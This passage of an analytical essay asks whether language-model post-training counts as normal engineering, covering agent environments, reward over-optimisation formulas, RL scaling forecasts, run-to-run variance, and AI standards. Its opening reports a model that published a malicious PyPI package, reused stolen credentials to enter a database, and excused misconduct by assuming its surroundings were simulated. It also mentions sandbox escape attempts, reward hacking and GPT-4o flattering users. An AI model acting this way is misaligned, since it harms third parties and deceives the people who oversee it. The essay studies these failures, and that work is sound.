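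In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the same model took unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately allowed internet access.

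Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the systems look more real, the model largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

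Anthropic then searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms occurred during reinforcement learning, but their rate did not rise as training went on, so the training does not appear to reward them consistently. About 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes contained bad behaviour that the model excused on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks where a flaw blocked the intended solution. Those tasks really were simulated, and Anthropic suggests that training in so many simulations may make models more likely to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

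Anthropic is more confident about the effect of an omission from training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with a few early "alignment environments". These are ordinary tasks that developers have altered so that something legitimately blocks the solution, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The other version was trained without these environments and was also penalized for asking the user unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the environments a mistake that "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual misalignment.

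A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic took a checkpoint from partway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained it with more alignment environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. The experiment used a broader set of environments than the one Anthropic had removed, so it shows that such training reduces biased reasoning but not how much the original removal increased it.

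Anthropic also suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to leave a sandbox more often than others in simulated tests. It therefore does not attribute the incidents to agent training itself.

### A new design or new environments?

The case for calling agent training a new design rests on what developers now need around the model, including sandboxes, harnesses, verifiers and software that can manage attempts lasting hours. Environments have also become expensive. Xu (2026), in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese news report on a SemiAnalysis discussion, puts the price of a high-quality software-engineering task above $10,000 and the laboratories' total data budgets for the year above $10 billion.

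Experience with short tasks may also be a poor guide to long ones. Verma, working with one or a few processors, found that reinforcement learning on SWE-bench first collapsed and then became stable without the model learning anything, and switched to on-policy distillation. At a much larger scale, Challapally (2026), who leads post-training for Microsoft's Copilot agents, writes in *Engineering and algorithmic interventions for multimodal post-training at Microsoft scale* that agent training fails in ways that become visible only in production. Challapally does not blame the algorithms, writing that they "work as described".

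That remark supports the opposing view that developers are running the same systems in new environments. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes one rollout system that trained agents for both software repair and science questions, and reports that a new domain needs only suitable tools and rewards. *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes a commercial example, in which Microsoft AI took MAI-Code-1-Flash, which it had trained as a coding agent, and trained it further in an Excel environment to work with spreadsheets. *Agent Lightning* (Potts, 2026) presents a 3,500-line framework that connects existing agents to reinforcement learning without rebuilding them. Developers naturally advertise how easily their own tools adapt, but the Excel model at least shows a company reusing both a model and a method.

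The reply is convincing about the algorithm and the order of stages. Agents still go through pretraining, usually SFT, and then reinforcement learning. In the 2026 recipes, coding agents are among the specialists that developers merge. A 249-turn rollout also fits Constant's "normal technology", which included applying an accepted tradition under harder conditions.

The argument is less convincing for the inputs to the reinforcement learning stage. Agents train in environments instead of on text prompts alone, and an environment is working software that can have faults of its own, as Anthropic's computer-use tasks did. If data is the closest thing a recipe has to a material, adding environments resembles the change from metal to composite in Van Gorp and Van de Poel's trailer. The configuration has then stayed the same under Vincenti's definition but not under theirs, which includes the material.

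Their version seems the better guide here, because the new material requires knowledge that is still largely missing. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) lists the design of harnesses and open environments among the questions that published research has barely explored. A designer of coding agents can use a library implementation of GRPO, but still has to work out what makes an environment sound.

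## Can developers predict the results, and are there accepted standards for judging them?

Engineers calculate the load an ordinary bridge will bear before construction begins. The fourth test is whether developers of language models can similarly predict what a change to the data or the reward will do. Researchers have found useful formulas for two parts of the problem: how much a developer can gain from an imperfect reward model before training starts to do harm, and how a model's success rate rises with the computing used for reinforcement learning.

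### How far can training push a reward model?

A language model that keeps raising its score from an imperfect reward model will eventually get worse by people's own standards. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and treated the gold model's scores as the answers' true quality.

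They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy's top-scoring one wins. The results fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose average reward is set to zero. α reflects how much the first steps of optimisation raise the reward, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

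For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which makes it easy to work out an example. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. (These values are invented.)

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Picking the best of 148 answers gives the highest gold reward, and picking the best of 60,000 gives a third less. In general, the peak for this method is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β(log d + 1), so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

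Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only for n up to 1,000. It correctly predicted the results when they later extended the experiment to 60,000. α and β also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which let the researchers predict the highest gold reward that a proxy of a given size would permit. Little else in post-training can be calculated in advance this well.

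A developer can't apply the formulas directly because they describe the gold reward, which in practice means what people would think of answers they haven't been shown. During a real run, the developer sees only the proxy's score, which keeps rising, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for that score. The gold model was also a network of the same family as its proxies, so people may differ from a reward model in less regular ways than the gold model did.

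The experiments also cast some doubt on the usefulness of the KL penalty. Changing its weight affected how early the gold reward levelled off, but not the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping the training early, which requires nothing extra. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their other settings.

The reinforcement learning formula has worked in at least one new setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward, the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)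 is a theoretical study that treats the amount of preference data and the distance from the starting model as two separate budgets. It still describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

### Forecasting a run on checkable tasks

When a program checks the answers, the developer can measure the real success rate at any time. That makes forecasting easier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour) looking for a curve that would predict the rest of a run from its beginning. They settled on

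R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

where R is the success rate after an amount of computing C, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Plotted against the logarithm of computing, it is an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid.

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. The rest of the run followed the forecast closely. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to forecast progress up to 45,000. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe to see how much chance affected the outcome, and put the margin of error on the ceiling at ±0.02.

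These forecasts are impressive, but they were easier to make than they sound. Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from the same collection as the training problems, so the test included no new kind of task. Doubling the computing is also a short extrapolation on a curve that has begun to flatten. The long runs matched the forecasts for recipes that remained stable, but some of the design choices the researchers tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. Developers cannot tell from the curve in advance which recipes will break down.

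According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a developer cannot reliably estimate a sigmoid's ceiling from a shorter run, because the curve levels off only after very long training. The paper instead fits a straight line to the rising part, on which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount to the reward.

Both curves can fit the same early results but give very different forecasts for later ones. Suppose a model starts at a success rate of 0.20 and follows a sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.60, a B of 1 and a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours. A line drawn through its results at 10,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours gives the forecasts in the last column.

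| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50,000 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The two forecasts differ by 0.03 at twice the computing, barely more than the margin of error that Khatri and colleagues found, but at 20 times the computing they describe very different models.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both curves in October. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base once on mathematics alone and once with 5,000 programming problems added, fitted the curves to the first 200 steps, and continued to step 350, which took nearly twice as much computing. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99 (R² is the share of the variation a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit), so the early fits didn't show which curve each run would follow.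 After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened, as the sigmoid predicts.

The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all the tests, but much less so for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues think noisy training is the reason. Their result also shows that a high R² is weak evidence here, since almost any smooth curve fits a short, steadily rising stretch of data.

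Success rate may be a hard measure to forecast. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning outside language models, reports that an agent's average score rises too unevenly to extrapolate well. Elo rating, the measure used in chess, rose in a straight line against the logarithm of computing and allowed forecasts up to a hundredfold increase in computing. Agents that repair software might need a similar change of measure. Khatri and colleagues left agents to future work, so the best-tested curve does not yet cover the agent training that developers now spend so much on.

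### What happens when the recipe changes?

Forecasting the second half of a training run is useful for budgeting, but to meet the fourth test, a developer should also be able to predict what will happen when part of the recipe changes. The evidence that developers can do this is much weaker.

Khatri and colleagues found that some training details changed how fast a model improved, while others changed its ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing this fix from their finished recipe had little effect on the 8-billion-parameter model, because other parts of the recipe had made it redundant, but the fix mattered again with a larger model. They also found that a method that looks better in a short run can end up worse in a long one. In their view, pretraining has converged on recipes that scale predictably, while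 reinforcement learning "lacks a clear standard".

Small details can ruin a training run. *GLM-5* describes a model that saves computation by selecting the 2,048 most relevant entries from its context at each step. Zhipu tried several versions of the selection routine. With those that could return slightly different entries for the same input, performance collapsed after a few steps of reinforcement learning. Zhipu solved the problem by using a slower routine that always returned the same entries.

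Changes in data can also surprise developers. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on images raised the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a text test of general knowledge, from 84.7 to 86.4, but that adding human-designed examples of image tasks to the SFT data hurt generalisation. Moonshot offers plausible explanations for both results but worked them out afterwards.

In a more controlled example, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. The Gemma model had already been through post-training and the Qwen model had not, so their makers were not the only difference between them. Still, a developer who had seen only the Qwen results would have made bad predictions about Gemma. The effects also varied within a single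 model. Training reduced the share of competition problems that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, but raised that share from 34 to 51 per cent on a planning puzzle called BoxNet.

Published advice also conflicts, for example on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are during training. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, it will choose the less likely token 2.5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.6 and 13.8 per cent of the time at 1.2. More variety helps the model discover new solutions but also produces more bad answers.

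Timbers told Interconnects that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 have opposite temperature schedules, one starting high and falling, the other starting low and rising. The reports only partly support this. Neither *Kimi K2.5* nor *GLM-5* mentions a temperature schedule where it describes its main reinforcement learning algorithm. But *GLM-4.5* (2025), on GLM-5's predecessor, recommends raising the temperature. Once the average reward stops rising, Zhipu raises it to the highest value that lowers performance by no more than 1 per cent.

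Other teams give different advice. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL*, a temperature of 0.6 made early training unstable, while 1.2 produced lower rewards at first but higher rewards later. High temperatures also helped late in training. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) describes a system that learns the temperature as it trains. On a small model, this method beat the best fixed temperature by 1.9 per cent.

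All of this advice may be right for the models concerned, since a model whose answers have become repetitive needs a higher temperature than one whose answers still vary. Zhipu's rule is sensible because it works by trial and doesn't require developers to know the right temperature beforehand. However, they wouldn't need the rule if they could predict the effect of temperature.

Practitioners' experience supports this. Timbers, who suspected that developers were partly following fashion, also said he had repeatedly seen recipes collapse when a team changed too much at once. Lambert said that organisations ask him for advice on post-training, but he doesn't know what to tell them unless he can spend 20 hours a week on the details of their recipe. A consulting engineer could give useful advice on an ordinary bridge in much less time.

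### How often does the same recipe fail?

Two training runs with the same recipe can produce different results because chance affects details such as the order of the examples. To show how much the results vary, a developer has to train more than once and publish the results. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) looked at how often developers do this. In October, they took the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face and examined the model cards, which describe each model, for the top 100 and another 200 chosen at random.

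Of the 198 randomly chosen models that had a card, only three (1.5 per cent) had cards that reported results from more than one training run, and none of the top 100 did. No card in either group gave the share of runs that failed. Yet 56 per cent of the cards in the random group gave the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, and in most of those it was 42, the software's default. Readers could not tell from these cards whether another seed would have worked.

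Choi and colleagues then ran each of 36 training recipes 59 times to produce models that detect false answers to questions. One recipe usually produced a model with an accuracy of about 0.97, but roughly one run in five fell below the required level, and several of those did little better than guessing. The recipe's average accuracy was misleading because it lay between these two groups, where there were almost no runs.

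These were fairly small models trained for a narrow task, so their failure rates are weak evidence about a large developer's assistant. The survey of model cards is relevant to the pipeline, however, because many of the most downloaded models were reward models and safety filters, which other developers use in their own training. Khatri and colleagues' three runs of one recipe are an exception, and they give readers a reason to trust the forecast.

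### Two failures that tests did not catch

Success rates and average rewards also cover only what someone chose to measure. OpenAI learned this after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake the following week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The update also changed the training data and the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

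In OpenAI's usual checks, the update had done well on automated tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' response.

Gao and colleagues' formulas would not have helped much, because they describe what happens when training optimizes more strongly for one fixed reward, and OpenAI had changed the mixture of rewards. This is a clear failure on the fourth test, and it happened to an experienced developer making what it saw as an incremental improvement. However, normal designs also fail in unexpected ways, and OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the change within days. The missing test was also easy to identify afterwards, which is less easy in the next case.

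*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which training data passed a safety screen but still made a small research model misaligned. A developer therefore can't infer from a clean screening result that the trained model will be safe. The researchers were deliberately trying to defeat the screen and needed many attempts, so the result doesn't show that ordinary data often has this effect, or that a large production model would be as easy to corrupt.

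A bridge builder can test a sample of steel and rely on the result in a strength calculation. Language model developers have no equivalent test for training data, which is a serious gap. They can inspect what the examples say, but they can't reliably predict from that what a model will learn from all of them together. For now, the only dependable way to find out is to train the model and test it, and the GPT-4o episode shows that this can fail too.

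### When the evaluator is weaker than the model

In both failures, people could recognise the bad behaviour once they looked for it. Many researchers expect a harder problem when models produce work that their evaluators cannot judge. An evaluator who can't tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one will sometimes prefer the persuasive one, and training on those preferences will make the model more persuasive instead of more accurate. This is a presumptive anomaly in Constant's sense, meaning a predicted failure of a method that still works.

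In one experiment, Gao and colleagues optimised two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger one gained less from the training but exploited the reward model's errors no more than the smaller one did, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the start. If a stronger model always took more advantage of a weak judge, one would expect an earlier peak. But the experiment tested a poor copy of a competent judge, because the small reward model had learned from the labels of a gold model as large as the larger language model. It didn't test the case behind the presumptive anomaly, in which the judge being copied isn't competent.

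The usual reply is that AI can help evaluators by pointing out errors in another model's work, checking its sources, or breaking a long argument into steps that a person can follow. Developers already rely on AI judges for much of their preference training, so this would extend the present method.

Recent evidence on that reply is mixed. In its favour, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic could reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is evidence that AI can help correct models, though the agents had a measure of each failure and did not have to decide for themselves what counted as good.

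*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides contrary evidence. It tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the margin of error with so few pairs is about 10 points, so the model may have been only slightly better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer and generally more capable models, two scored near chance and one below it.

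The two results are compatible because AI assistance seems to work well where a good measure already exists, and the presumptive anomaly concerns tasks without one. But TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which proposal is better. It also tests models judging alone, and a person with an AI's help might judge better than a person or a model alone. The theoretical reasons to expect trouble therefore remain strong, but nobody has shown when it will occur.

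### Who sets the standard?

The fifth test is whether people outside the company have an accepted standard for judging the result. No standard for language models is nearly as specific as the Dutch rules for calculating a bridge's strength, but several documents and practices now partly serve the same purpose.

OpenAI announced the first of these in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now writes safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. British regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil rely on safety cases where a design is too complicated for a checklist, but in those industries an outside authority decides whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI's safety cases are company policy, and the rules of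 a single company do not count as a regulative framework.

OpenAI sets rules for how it runs its training. For example, its frontier models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. But these rules don't specify which rewards to use or how much weight to give them, and those were the choices that went wrong with GPT-4o.

Some developers let outsiders assess their models. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The assessors can publish their findings, although both companies can remove confidential details and OpenAI can ask for a delay. Their role is similar to that of the bodies that certify pressure vessels, but those bodies check designs against a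 written standard and can refuse to approve them. METR's staff have to decide for themselves what to look for, and no rule prevents a company from releasing a model they object to.

The closest thing to a public standard is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to document their training methods, their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise for. For the most capable models, developers who follow the code must also assess risks and take safety measures, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, but they choose which measures to use. Under the act, developers can rely on the code only until Europe has a harmonised technical standard of the kind that exists for pressure vessels.

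Three proposals to regulate the most advanced models were before the U.S. Congress or in draft in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable to third parties for some unintended actions of their models.

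| Rule or practice | Status | What the maker must do | Does it specify the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch building decree and standards | Binding | Show that the bridge is strong enough | Yes, for strength calculations |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Company policy | Argue from evidence that the model is safe enough | Not for post-training |
| Outside assessors | Agreements with companies | Give access and allow publication, with limits | No |
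| EU code of practice | Voluntary, linked to a binding law | Document training, assess risks and reduce them | No, but it gives examples |
| US bills | Proposals | Submit to evaluation, and in one bill obtain approval | Not in Transformer's account |

They concentrate on what the finished model can do, what evidence the developer must provide, and who may see that evidence. None of them specifies how to carry out post-training. They don't require an SFT stage, limit how far a model may move from its starting point, or set rules for checking a reward model before using it.

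That may be wise. If a regulator had made the KL penalty compulsory in 2023, it would have required a component that many developers of reasoning models soon dropped. The building decree can prescribe a calculation because engineers agree on it and it works for bridges not yet built. Post-training has no comparable calculation. Scaling laws work best for pretraining, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that differences in post-training and data make it hard to predict a finished model's performance even from its pretraining.

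A standard could specify the required result and leave the method open. Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that would do this for fine-tuned models. The card lists the required performance level, the acceptable failure rate, and the number of runs and failures, including discarded runs. A regulator could then set the performance level and acceptable failure rate, much as a building code sets the load a structure must bear.

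The evidence would be expensive, however. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its recipe fails less than 5 per cent of the time, a developer would need at least 59 runs without a failure. A recipe that failed 5 per cent of the time would still have a 4.8 per cent chance of succeeding 59 times in a row. A developer could afford that many runs for a small classifier. A company that trains its largest model once would need a different kind of evidence, perhaps from many small runs, along with proof that their results carry over to the large model.
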